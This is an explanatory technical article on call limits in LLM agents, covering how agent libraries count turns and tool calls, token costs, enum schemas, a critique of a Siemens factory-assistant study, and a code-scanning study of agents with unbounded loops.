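# Limits on tool calls in LLM agents, and how accurately models choose from long option lists

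## Tool calls, call limits and option lists

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects an LLM to tools, which are functions that query a database, read a file, send an email or run a command. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and a value for each of its parameters. The program runs the tool, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step. A simple question may need one tool call and a harder one dozens, and the basic design does not limit the number.

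Developers respond with call limits, which are caps built into the program on how much an agent may do for a single request. Many also list the allowed values for a parameter, such as the six stations of a production line or the product codes of a warehouse. The two measures affect each other. An agent with few calls left has little chance to recover from a badly chosen value, and a long list adds text that the model reads at every step. We therefore need to know the benefits and drawbacks of call limits, and whether models still choose correctly from long lists.

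### The agent loop

The model never executes anything. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, it emits a structured request, and either the developer's own code or Anthropic's servers carry it out. The flow in OpenAI's *Function calling* is the same in substance:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a description of every available tool.
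2. The model replies with an answer or with one or more tool calls.
3. The program runs each tool that the model has asked for.
4. The program adds the model's reply and the tool results to the conversation and calls the model again with all of it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call. That reply is the final answer.

The model's context is everything it reads at a step. In this plain form of the loop, the context only grows, because each model call includes all the earlier results as well as the latest one.

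In a worked example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first calls a command-line tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, with two calls side by side. Next it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and they pass. Finally it writes a one-line report with no tool call, and the loop ends.

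### What a limit can count

That run took three rounds, five tool calls and four model calls. A round is one turn of the loop in which the model issues one or more tool calls and receives their results. The closing report used a model call but no tool, so it doesn't count as a round. Usage can also be counted in tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text. Software for building agents offers limits on all four units but labels them inconsistently.

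The max_turns option in Anthropic's agent kit counts only turns that use tools. It has no default, and a setting of 2 would have ended the test-fixing example before the edit. Strands Agents, another agent library, defines a turn on its *strands.types.agent* reference page as one model call plus any tool execution that follows, so the closing report also counts. With a limit of three turns, the example would finish under Anthropic's definition, but under the Strands definition it would stop after the tests pass and before the agent writes the report.

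LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* counts model calls, and a related component counts tool calls, either within one run or across a whole conversation. Pydantic's agent library has separate limits for model responses, tool calls, tokens and dollars, but its tool-call limit counts only *successful* calls. An agent that keeps repeating a failing call therefore uses none of its tool-call allowance, and is eventually stopped by the limit on model responses, which is 50 by default.

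An agent can exceed its token budget because the length of a reply is unknown until the model has written it. Strands checks its token caps only between turns, after all the requested tools have finished, so one very long reply can overshoot the budget. By default, Pydantic's library checks after each response, when the tokens have already been used, but developers can also have it count the input tokens beforehand.

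Limits also differ in what happens when a run reaches them. By default, LangChain's tool-call limiter blocks the excess calls, returns error messages in their place and lets the model continue with the results it has. A developer can make it raise an error or end the run instead. Anthropic's agent kit returns an error and no answer text. For tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, the loop has a built-in iteration limit, and a run that reaches it pauses until the developer sends the conversation back.

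### How fan-out grows

Fan-out is the number of tool calls that one user request triggers. If an agent can take up to R rounds, and the model can issue up to P parallel calls in each, the fan-out is at most R × P. A round limit alone does not limit P, so three rounds can produce three calls if each has one, or 24 if each has eight. OpenAI lets developers set P to one by turning off parallel calls, and otherwise advises them to assume that a reply contains several calls.

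In *The Semantic Training Gap*, a Siemens paper about a manufacturing assistant, Chethan (2026) reports an average of 11 tool calls per question without a limit and 4 with a limit of three rounds. Some rounds must therefore have included more than one call.

A single tool call can also trigger many retries that the agent's call counter does not include. Tools often depend on layers of software that automatically retry failed requests. With up to r attempts at each of d nested layers, one request at the top can cause r^d attempts at the bottom. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, describes a case in which three layers each make three retries, or four attempts, so a single user action causes 4³ = 64 attempts on a database. These retries make matters worse because the database is failing from overload.

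If retries can turn each tool call into as many as 64 database attempts, an agent that makes three rounds of two calls can cause up to 6 × 64 = 384 attempts, while only six calls count toward its limit. Google recommends limiting retries in the services themselves by avoiding retries at several levels, capping the retries for each request, and giving each server process a shared retry budget, for example 60 retries a minute.

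### What the calls cost in tokens

Providers charge for what a model reads as well as for what it writes, and in an agent loop the model reads the same material many times. Let S be the length of the fixed prompt (instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request) and t the length of one tool result, both in tokens. Suppose the agent makes n calls one after another and then answers. The first model call reads S tokens, the second reads S + t, the third S + 2t, and the last one, which produces the answer, reads S + nt. The sum is

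input tokens = S(n + 1) + t · n(n + 1)/2

With illustrative values of S = 5,000 and t = 2,000, four calls use 25,000 + 20,000 = 45,000 input tokens, and eleven calls use 60,000 + 132,000 = 192,000. Multiplying the calls by 2.75 multiplies the input by more than four because the second term grows with the square of n. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same pattern for its single-agent runs, with prompt size growing linearly in the number of tool calls and the cumulative total growing quadratically.

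The formula leaves out the model's own output, which also stays in the conversation. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, a cost analysis of coding agents, gives the general version:

Cₜ = C₀ + Σ (oⱼ + rⱼ), summed over all turns j before t

Here Cₜ is the context the model reads at turn t, C₀ the starting prompt, oⱼ the model's output at turn j and rⱼ the tool result that followed. If each tool call is 100 tokens long, the four-call run grows by 1,000 input tokens and the eleven-call run by 6,600. This increase makes little difference here, but it would matter for an agent that writes long passages of code into its calls.

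The bill can grow more slowly than the token count because providers cache text that the model has already processed and charge much less for reading it again. Assuming a tenth of the normal price for cached text, Kumar calculated that the cache could supply 98.6% of input tokens in 600 published runs of coding agents, so an estimate at full price would overstate the cost about sevenfold. That figure depends on near-ideal caching and falls to 1.45 times if the cache is half as efficient.

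The table applies the tenth-price assumption and two other changes to the example. Each row starts again from S = 5,000 and t = 2,000.

| Case | 4 calls | 11 calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per round | 45,000 | 192,000 | 4.3 |
| One call per round, repeated text at a tenth of the price (full-price equivalent) | 16,200 | 43,500 | 2.7 |
| One call per round, results of 200 tokens | 27,000 | 73,200 | 2.7 |
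| All calls in a single round | 18,000 | 32,000 | 1.8 |

With good caching, cost in this range rises roughly linearly with the number of calls, and the quadratic term starts to dominate only in much longer runs. The row for short results matters because 2,000 tokens is a long result for some agents. The median in Kumar's coding runs was between 118 and 286 tokens. In the last row, eleven parallel calls require fewer input tokens than four sequential ones, which is a reason to count rounds. However, an agent can batch its calls only when none of them depends on another's result.

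Kumar's data are consistent with this. The number of turns alone accounted for 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of a tool result accounted for 4%. Kumar acknowledges that part of the link between turns and cost is automatic, since the cost of a run is a sum over its turns. A more serious limitation for studying call limits is that the data exclude every run that hit its maximum number of iterations, and those are the runs that a limit is meant to stop. Kumar also does not show that an agent could skip turns and still complete its task.

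Caching makes repeated text cheaper, but the text still takes up space in the context window. In the example, the last prompt is 27,000 tokens long after eleven calls, and the fourteenth result would not fit in a 32,000-token window, the size Chethan's model had. Some systems shorten the context instead of limiting the number of calls. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares resending a whole conversation with holding the context to 4,000 tokens at every turn. At 500 new tokens a turn, full resending costs about 6 times as much after 100 turns and 13 times as much after 200. However, shortening the context may remove a detail the model needs.

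### Circuit breakers and plain limits

Chethan calls the three-round ceiling a "circuit breaker". The term comes from software engineering, where it has a narrower meaning. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in the book *Release It*, and Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, sets out a short implementation. The problem it addresses is a remote service that has stopped responding. Callers wait for it, tie up memory and connections while they wait, and can fail in turn. A circuit breaker is a wrapper around the call to that service, and it has three states, with names from electrical wiring:

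- **Closed.** Calls go through as normal. The breaker counts failures, and in Fowler's version a success sets the count back to zero.
- **Open.** Once the failures reach a threshold (five in Fowler's code), the breaker returns an error at once for every further call and does not contact the service.
- **Half-open.** After a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes; if it fails, the waiting period starts again.

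The circuit breaker in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts only failures within a set time period, so occasional errors spread over a day do not trip it.

A plain call limit counts calls or rounds whether they succeed or fail, stops at a fixed number, and does not test whether anything has recovered. In the blog post *Agent Circuit Breakers*, the engineer Pan compares this limit to a household fuse. Pan would keep it as a last resort and add a check for repetition. The program would compare recent tool calls and their arguments, warn the model when the same call keeps returning the same result, and end the run if the model persists. Pan offers no measurements, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a step count doesn't measure whether the steps achieve anything.

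Still, the fuse comparison undersells the plain limit a little. A classic breaker trips on failures. An agent that wanders through a healthy database, with one successful query after another, would never trip it, and a call limit would stop that agent. If the database is down, on the other hand, the breaker cuts off calls after a handful of failures, while a limit of 50 lets the agent waste the other 45. Many people who build agents now use "circuit breaker" for any component that stops further calls once a set condition is met, and Chethan's ceiling is one in that loose sense. (The name also belongs to an unrelated safety method that acts on a model's internal representations.)

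### Schemas, enums and correct values

A model knows a tool only through the description that the developer supplies. The central part of it is the schema, a machine-readable account of the tool's parameters, their types and their allowed values. Here is a small one, adapted from Chethan's factory example, for a tool that looks up how a station on a production line is performing:

```json
{
  "name": "get_station_performance",
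  "description": "Returns performance figures for one station.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "station_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier of the station"
      }
    },
    "required": ["station_id"]
  }
}
```

The parameter station_id is free text, so the model can write any value. When Chethan's model was asked about the bonding station, it wrote "BOND-1", a plausible identifier that did not exist. The query found no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no quality problems, although the station had the worst record on the simulated factory's line that week.

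The alternative is an enum, a parameter whose schema lists the values it may take:

```json
"station_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["S1", "S2", "S3", "S4", "S5", "S6"],
  "description": "S1 milling, S2 drilling, S3 riveting, S4 bonding, S5 non-destructive testing, S6 final assembly"
}
```

Now "BOND-1" is not an allowed value. A program can reject it before the query runs and send back the list of permitted identifiers. Alternatively, the provider can prevent it through constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the schema. OpenAI's strict mode, for instance, makes calls follow the schema.

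A value that follows the schema is valid but can still be wrong. For a question about bonding, "BOND-1" is invalid, S2 is valid but wrong, and S4 is correct. Selection accuracy is the share of cases in which the model picks the correct value, and it can be very low even when every call is valid. For example, a model that chose at random from a list of 50 stations would always follow the schema but would be right 2% of the time.

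A wrong but valid value is also harder to catch than an invalid one. The program can reject an invalid identifier, and the agent can correct it in another round. S2 returns real figures for the drilling station, so no error prompts a second attempt. If the model does detect that the figures are about drilling, it needs another call to correct the mistake, which a tight limit may not allow.

A longer list also costs more. OpenAI bills tool definitions as input tokens, so the enum and its description are part of S in the token formula and count again at every step. A list that adds 1,000 tokens to the schema adds 5,000 input tokens to a run of four sequential calls and 12,000 to a run of eleven, before any caching discount.

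## A factory assistant limited to three rounds of tool calls

Grama Chethan, a software architect at Siemens Digital Industries Software, published the Siemens paper in May 2026. It describes an assistant that answers questions about a production line, such as which defects are most common at the bonding station. The assistant gets three rounds of tool calls per question and picks station codes and other identifiers from lists of allowed values. Chethan is mainly concerned that models don't know a factory's own vocabulary. A model learns from its training text what a bonding station is, but not that a particular factory calls it S4. Chethan calls this the semantic training gap.

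### Twelve tools and six simulated factories

Chethan wrote a simulator to stand in for a real factory. It generates work orders, inspections, defects and machine stoppages minute by minute, and is set up for six industries: aerospace, pharmaceuticals, automotive, electronics, food and beverages, and warehousing. Each industry has a configuration file of 700 to 770 lines that lists the factory's stations, products, suppliers and failure codes and how they relate. Chethan calls this file an ontology, meaning a structured description of what exists in a domain. It is simpler than many ontologies because it supports no automated reasoning; the program mostly needs to check whether a value is on a list.

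*Template-as-Ontology* (Chethan, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, lists the twelve tools. Each is a prepared database query with a few parameters to fill in. One returns cycle times at a station, another ranks defects, and others cover supplier performance, equipment downtime and engineering changes. The simulator and the tools read the same configuration file, so the allowed list of stations matches the data. Five of the factories have six stations each, and the beverage plant has 14.

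The model is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2025. Three operations connect it to the configuration:

- **Resolve** looks up a parameter value. It returns the matching entry, or an error with the list of valid values, and after an error the tool does not run.
- **Contextualize** collects what the configuration holds about that entry. For S4 in the aerospace factory, this includes the typical bonding defects and the certification that the process requires. The program uses this context to build the database query.
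- **Annotate** attaches the context and the version of the configuration to the result, so that someone can later check where a figure came from.

The second operation matters because the same code can mean different things in different factories. S4 is bonding in the aerospace factory and tablet compression in the pharmaceutical one. To keep the meanings apart, Chethan's rules require each session to use one version of the configuration throughout.

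### One question at the validation gate

Suppose a user asks how the bonding station is performing. In Chethan's worked example, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The model calls get_station_performance with the station "BOND-1".
2. The validation gate, the part of the program that carries out the resolve step, does not find BOND-1 in the configuration. It blocks the query before it reaches the database.
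3. The gate returns an error that lists the valid options, S1 to S6.
4. The model calls the tool again with S4.
5. The gate accepts S4, and the tool returns its figures in labelled fields, for example a throughput of 42 units per hour in a given week.

The example leaves out how the model matched bonding to S4. The error lists only the codes S1 to S6, so the match must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the station names that Chethan attached to the parameter. A model given only the codes could still pass the gate on its second attempt, but it would be guessing, with a one in six chance of choosing the right station.

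The correction also depends on the error reaching the model. Chethan's tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A finalized change to the standard, *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, puts such errors into the model's context so that it can correct the call and try again. The error's content also seems to matter. Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, a small study also from Siemens, compared plain-English explanations of a rejected request with machine-readable suggestions for repairing it. With 30 runs per condition, the suggestions raised task completion by 37 to 40 percentage points on Anthropic's models, but the gain on GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant. Chethan's list of valid codes resembles such a suggestion, but Chethan does not report how often Qwen3-32B needed the list or how often the second attempt was right.

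A gate with an outdated list can reject valid values. When Chethan switched the system from aerospace to pharmaceuticals during development, it kept using a stored copy of the old tool schema, and the gate rejected three valid pharmaceutical failure codes. An agent cannot recover from this kind of rejection because the correct value is missing from the list it gets back.

### From eleven calls to four

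The three-round limit cut the average number of tool calls per question from 11 to 4. To check whether it made the answers worse, Chethan ran 24 questions with and without the limit, four per industry, all with known answers in the simulation database. None of the limited answers differed factually from the unlimited ones, but 3 of the 24 used a different level of aggregation, such as weekly figures instead of daily ones.

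Coarser answers can hide useful detail, such as all of a station's defects falling on one Tuesday, which a daily breakdown would show but a weekly total would not. Chethan treats the coarser answers as a minor matter, and for many questions they are. Three in 24 is 12.5%, but with so few questions the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%.

Zero factual differences in 24 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, deal with the same problem in small medical trials where no patient has a bad reaction. If the true error rate is π, the chance that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

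(1 − π)²⁴ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The cap could therefore spoil almost 12% of answers, and a check of 24 questions would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. Chethan would have needed 59 clean questions to lower that upper bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. The 12% figure also assumes that the questions are independent. Chethan adapted the same twelve question patterns to all six industries, so the 24 may include several near-copies, which would make them equivalent to fewer than 24 independent tests.

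A bigger weakness is that the questions were probably too easy to test a cap. If the 24 come from the main set of 72, as seems likely, Chethan wrote each one with a single tool in mind. For example, "What is the weekly FPY trend at the bonding station?" needs one call (FPY is first-pass yield, the share of parts that pass inspection the first time). An agent with three rounds can make that call and recover from a mistake with a round to spare. Tracing a late order to a defect at one station, and that defect to a particular supplier, would be harder. Each lookup would depend on the one before, so three rounds might not be enough. The check supports only the conclusion that a three-round cap does little damage to questions that one tool can answer.

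An average of 11 calls each is odd for such questions. Both papers describe the 72 questions as 72 tool invocations, and at one call per question no cap would take effect. The averages of 11 and 4 must come from other runs or from a different way of counting. Chethan does not say how many questions those averages cover or how widely the counts varied.

The model's settings may have increased the number of calls it made without a cap. Chethan ran Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, which means it always picks the most likely next token. According to the model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, this setting should not be used when the model reasons before answering, because it can lead to "endless repetitions". Reasoning is on by default, but Chethan does not say whether it was on here. If some of the 11 calls were repeats, the recommended settings might have reduced the number without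 a cap.

### Rounds, calls and rejections

Four calls in three rounds average 1.33 calls per round, or more if some questions finished early. The *Key Concepts* page of Qwen's documentation states that Qwen3 models can issue parallel calls and shows a template with two calls in one turn.

The worst case can also be far above the average. If nine questions trigger three calls each and the tenth triggers 13, the average is still four.

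A three-round ceiling doesn't bound the number of calls if the model can make them in parallel, although Chethan writes that it bounds fan-out however large the ontology grows. If a user asks which station lost the most time last week, a model that makes a separate call for each station could issue six calls in one round at the aerospace factory, and 50 at a plant with 50 stations. Over three rounds, that makes 18 calls at the first plant and 150 at the second. To bound the load on a database, a program also needs a limit on calls, either per round or for the whole question.

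Without parallel calls, the agent can make four calls in three rounds only if the program leaves rejected calls out of the count. Chethan does not say whether a rejected call uses up a round, but on the ordinary meaning of a round it does. In that case, the BOND-1 mistake uses up one of the three rounds, the agent uses the second on S4, and one is left for any follow-up.

If rejected calls don't count toward the limit, the agent keeps all three rounds for real queries, but a model that keeps inventing codes never reaches the limit. Pydantic's library sets separate limits on successful calls and model responses, so rejected calls don't use up the call limit and a model can't keep making them indefinitely. A designer who wants a limit as tight as three rounds has to decide whether rejected calls count, because that determines how many mistakes an agent can make.

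### The enum experiment

Chethan's main experiment tested the option lists by having the assistant answer the same 72 questions, twelve per industry, under two conditions. The identifier parameters were enums in one condition and free text in the other. With free text, the model saw the parameters' names and descriptions but no valid codes.

| Condition | Invented identifiers | Empty results | Correct results |
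|---|---|---|---|
| Enums | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Free text | 31 (43%) | 27 (38%) | 14 (19%) |

With free text, the share of invented identifiers ranged from 33% in warehousing to 50% in pharmaceuticals and beverages. Most were sensible names in the wrong format. In the companion paper, Chethan classes 18 of the 31 invented identifiers as readable substitutes, such as "Bonding-Station" for S4, and 9 as generic factory terms, such as "Line-1". The other four closely imitated real codes in the configuration, such as "BOND-VOID-002" for "BND-VOID-001".

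The free-text model could not have known that bonding was S4, so any station code it wrote was a guess. The 43% therefore measures how often Qwen3-32B guessed a non-existent identifier when it lacked the information. A different model might have asked the user or left the parameter out. Chethan acknowledges that this is the weakest possible baseline. A factory team would more likely start by putting a few valid codes in the prompt, which Chethan did not test.

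The zero is even less of a finding, because the gate guarantees it with any model, as Chethan acknowledges. The significance test in the companion paper (p ≈ 10⁻¹²) therefore adds nothing. The companion paper also makes the stronger claim that enums prevent the model from writing an invalid value at all. Constrained decoding can do that, but a gate acts only after the model has written the value, as it does with BOND-1.

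In the top row, only the count of 72 correct results could have come out differently. The gate would have passed any valid code, so something in the prompt must have indicated which one was right. According to the main paper, each enum came with context about the stations, but according to the companion paper, the enum was the only difference between the conditions.

Chethan concedes that the design does not separate the two, and expects that plain enums would remove most of the invented identifiers. He is surely right, and a gate would block any that remained. But plain codes would not help the model tell bonding from drilling, and the station names may be the only thing that helped it choose. A third condition, with the six codes and no names, would have shown how much the names helped.

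This matters because agents recover badly from values that are valid but wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong one that still fitted the schema. In the 376 runs where the calls then executed without a validation error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. Across all runs, the answer changed from right to wrong in 286, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

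### Where the 27 empty results belong

The main paper is inconsistent about the 27 empty results. Its Table 2 labels them as valid queries that found no data and counts them separately from the 31 invented identifiers. Together with the 14 correct cases, these add up to all 72 questions. The text under the table instead includes the 27 among the 31, with 27 invented identifiers producing empty results and the other four producing database errors. If so, the invented and correct cases cover only 45 questions, and the other 27 have no reported outcome.

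The table's version also has a problem. The same questions on the same data returned no empty results when the model had enums, so missing data can't explain the 27 empty results with free text. The model must have filled in some parameter differently. The companion paper defines an empty result as one without an invented identifier, but later attributes all 27 to invented identifiers. If that later statement and the table's counts are both right, the model invented identifiers in 58 of 72 cases, or 81%. Free text did badly on any of these readings, but the 43% in both papers' abstracts is unreliable.

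The 14 correct results have a similar problem. The main paper describes them as cases where the model happened to guess an identifier that existed. In the companion paper, Chethan reports that 11 of them came from tools that take no identifier. In the other three, the model reused a code from an earlier industry. It could do this because Chethan ran all six industries in one session without clearing the conversation, which broke the rule that a session keeps to one configuration. The free-text model therefore never found a correct identifier on its own, as one would expect of a model that had not seen the codes.

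### From 6 stations to 50

Real plants have hundreds or thousands of pieces of equipment, and Chethan considers how the design would handle longer lists. With 50 stations, the station enum would have 50 values instead of 6. Chethan writes that the longer descriptions take up more of the context window, but that models handle larger enums "without degradation in parameter selection accuracy". Chethan neither reports nor cites an experiment to support the claim about accuracy.

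The scaling evidence in the two papers is about software speed, not how accurately the model chooses. Chethan says that looking up an identifier takes negligible time even among 10,000 entries, and uses the 6-station and 14-station factories to estimate how much slower the simulator would run with 50 stations. The gate can confirm that S37 exists as quickly in a long list as in a short one, but it would also accept S36 if the model picked that by mistake.

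The beverage plant's 14 stations are the longest station list that Chethan tried. With enums, the model answered all twelve of the plant's questions correctly, which is mildly encouraging. However, only seven of the twelve tools have a station parameter, and by Carter and Woolson's formula, seven correct answers out of seven are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. The configurations contain longer lists, with 24 to 28 failure codes per industry, but none of the key parameters in the companion paper's table of tools is a failure code, so it is unclear whether the model ever had to choose one.

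Some lists would also have well over 50 options. One tool traces materials by order number, and a 30-day run of the aerospace factory creates about 240 work orders. An enum of those order numbers would be several times longer than Chethan's hypothetical station list and would change every day.

A list is harder to choose from when its options are similar, as well as when it is long. The six aerospace stations do six different jobs, so a question about bonding has one obvious answer. A plant with 50 stations would probably have several for bonding, and the model would have to tell them apart by line, product or building. A proper test would keep the questions and correct answers fixed while varying the number of wrong options and how closely they resemble the right one. Other researchers have run tests like this with 100 or more options.

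## Agent programs whose loops have no working limit

Chethan's assistant stops after three rounds because its program counts them. Some published agents have no such counter, so a run ends only when the model stops requesting tool calls. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched thousands of public projects for agents without one.

They call the fault an infinite agentic loop, which is a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit. Agents normally loop, so the definition depends on what ends the loop. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output. A program can therefore have the fault even if all its runs so far have ended properly.

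### A web search that can repeat without end

One example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. It contains a function that passes requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the function works like this:

1. It sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads the finish reason, a label on the reply that explains why the model stopped writing. The label "tool_calls" means that the model wants to use a tool.
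3. If the tool is web search, the function adds the model's request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the finish reason was "tool_calls", it returns to step 1 with the longer conversation.

The model usually searches a few times and then answers, which changes the finish reason and ends the loop. But the function has no counter or timeout to stop a model that keeps searching, and every extra search makes the next model call longer and more expensive.

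The code has a break statement that runs when the model calls a tool other than web search, but it exits only the inner loop, which goes through the tool calls in one reply. If that was the only call in the reply, the outer loop sends the model the same conversation again. The program would never stop if the model always responded the same way to the same input.

### Finding the loops in source code

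Hou and colleagues built a scanner, IAL-SCAN, that reads an agent's code without running it:

1. It records the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits in the code, along with anything that makes the conversation longer. It has special rules for eight agent libraries, because some of them create loops without a visible loop statement. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can connect a model step to a tool step and back again.
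2. It joins these records into a graph and looks for cycles, meaning steps that can lead back to themselves.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can reach and that make costly calls or lengthen the conversation. It drops harmless ones, such as a loop that pages through search results.
4. It works out what decides whether each cycle continues, and whether a limit applies to that cycle.
5. GPT-5.5 reviews the remaining candidates and discards those that look safe.

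The researchers ran the scanner on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, with 33 million lines of code. The first four steps produced 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 cut these to 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms all had limits that the scanner failed to connect to the loop, such as a library's default of three iterations.

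The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, but this is a minimum. To look for missed faults, the researchers reviewed extra alerts from two other methods, a coding agent and a plain LLM, and found seven more. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-SCAN had already found candidates, so any faults it missed in the other 6,285 would not have been found. The GPT-5.5 step also gave inconsistent results, keeping 64 of the 68 confirmed faults in one repeat run and 60 in another. Without this step, only one alert in five would have been correct.

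The reviewers confirmed the faults by reading code, and they don't report triggering a runaway loop in any of the agents. They list runaway API costs as an impact of 65 of the 68 faults, meaning that the code allows them. A scan of source code can't show how often such costs occur in practice.

The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry loop without a cap. A planner in the LiteRAG project prompts the model for a plan, tries to parse the reply and prompts again if parsing fails. The code discards the parser's error, so the model gets no information about what was wrong. A cap on tool calls wouldn't stop this loop, because it calls only the model.

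### Limits that miss the loop

The libraries behind these projects offer limits, but a developer can leave them out or attach them to the wrong part of the program. Suppose one agent drafts a report with a limit of ten turns, and a second agent sends the draft back until the draft meets its criteria. The limit applies to each attempt, but nothing restricts the number of attempts. The limit would have to cover the outer loop between the two agents.

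An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar gap. One of its functions calls the model in an endless loop and, whenever the reply is empty, adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again. The function looks like a single step in a LangGraph program. If so, LangGraph's limit wouldn't stop the loop, because that limit counts graph steps and the whole loop runs within one step.

Some counters reset during a conversation. LangChain's per-run limit counts the tool calls since the last human message. NVIDIA's corrective prompt is labeled "user", so this kind of counter would restart from zero after each failed reply. LangChain's limit for the whole conversation avoids this problem. In Anthropic's agent kit, a message still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit gets a fresh count of turns, but the dollar total keeps adding up.

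LangGraph's `recursionLimit` counts super-steps. Each model call is one super-step, and so is each round of tool calls, however many calls it contains. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's forum, the developer nirgi reported that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls passed under a limit of 50. A reply explained that the run probably used only 33 to 35 super-steps. Because model calls and tool rounds alternate, a limit of 50 allows a basic agent 25 model calls. Adding a component that runs as its own step before every model call reduces this to 16.

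Anthropic describes max_turns in one version of its guide as counting only turns that use tools, but in another it tells developers to allow one more turn for the closing reply. Strands also counts that reply. A limit of four is therefore safe for the test-fixing agent. With a limit of three, the agent would fix the bug and pass the tests, but if the closing reply counts, it would then end with an error and no report.

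When an agent hands work to sub-agents, the total number of turns can far exceed the agent's own limit. If a parent agent has ten turns and starts one sub-agent in each, and each sub-agent also has ten turns, the total can reach 110. Anthropic's dollar cap avoids this by including what sub-agents spend. Once spending reaches the cap, the kit blocks new sub-agents and stops those still running in the background. Anthropic's guide describes no equivalent for turns.

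A correct setting may also fail to take effect. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a developer called rkauf described setting LangGraph's limit to 100. The setting worked on rkauf's own machine, but the hosted version still stopped at the default of 25. The failed runs made this problem visible, but if a hosted program ignored a limit lower than the default, the developer might not notice until the bill arrived.

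### Defaults on current platforms

The limits in common agent libraries differ in what they count and in whether they are on by default.

| Limit | Unit | Default | When a run reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent kit, max_turns | Turns (versions of the guide differ on the closing reply) | None | Error, no answer |
| Anthropic's agent kit, max_budget_usd | Dollars, including sub-agents | None | Error, no answer |
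| OpenAI's Agents SDK, max_turns | Turns of the agent loop | 10 | Error, or a message the developer has prepared |
| LangGraph, recursion limit | Super-steps | 25 | Error |
| LangChain, tool-call limit | Tool calls | None | Blocks further calls, model continues |
| LangChain, model-call limit | Model calls | None | Ends the run |
| Pydantic's library, response limit | Model responses | 50 | Stops the run |

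The OpenAI default comes from Tessl's copy of the function definition in version 0.6.0, from 2025, and may have changed since. LangGraph's default is the same in LangChain's JavaScript documentation and its Python reference.

These defaults would have very different effects on the same task. If an agent makes eleven tool calls one after another (the average for Chethan's assistant without a limit) and then answers, it needs twelve model calls. OpenAI's default would stop it before it finished. A basic LangGraph agent would just fit, because twelve model calls and eleven tool rounds come to 23 super-steps, and one more tool call would bring it to the limit of 25. Pydantic's default would leave plenty of room, and Anthropic's kit would let the agent continue until the model stopped calling tools.

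When an agent stops with an error at its limit, the work already done can be lost. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's kit complained that they could not recover an answer or the last tool result after the error. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, developers can supply a function that returns a fixed message instead, such as one asking the user to narrow the request. This spares the user a crash, but the message in OpenAI's example contains none of the agent's findings.

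Some libraries offer ways to keep the findings. Anthropic's kit returns a session identifier with the error, so a developer can resume the run with a higher limit. In LangGraph, a developer can save the state after every super-step and read it back after the error, according to the reply to nirgi. In an older LangChain guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, the program tracks how many steps remain and stops just before the limit.

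LangChain's tool-call limit lets the model answer from what it already has. However, the model still decides when to end the run, and Hou and colleagues do not count that kind of exit as a limit. Each time the model requests a blocked tool, it gets an error message and uses another model call. The tool-call limit protects the database, but the developer needs a second limit on model calls to control the bill. LangChain's model-call limit does this and ends the run by default.

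### Detecting repeated calls

Users report agents that repeat themselves. In *Infinity request loop*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity described an agent that repeatedly read the same files and quickly used up the user's credits. The problem occurred in a version from April 2026, with both Gemini and Claude models. In *Antigravity agent goes into infinite loop repeatedly*, another user reported that the agent worked normally after they stopped it and typed "continue". *Agent mode can enter infinite execution loop*, an entry in the bug tracker of the game-software company Unity, recommends stopping the assistant and trying again. None of these accounts identifies the cause, so a missing limit is only one possibility.

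A program can often catch an agent rereading the same files well before the agent reaches a general limit. Before running a tool, the program compares the tool's name and arguments with those of recent calls. If the same combination appears too often, it warns the model or ends the run. A simple version might check the last six calls, including the new one, and act on the third identical call.

Suppose the factory assistant calls get_station_performance with S4, gets the figures, and then makes the same call twice more. The program blocks the third call and sends the model a message that it already has the result. It would also block the last call in the sequence S4, S5, S4, S5, S4, which a program that compared each call only with the previous one would allow.

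A program needs a longer window to detect longer cycles. If an agent repeats a cycle of c calls and the program steps in at the kth identical call, the window must cover (k − 1)c + 1 calls. With k = 3, the window must cover at least 13 calls to detect an agent that cycles through all six aerospace stations.

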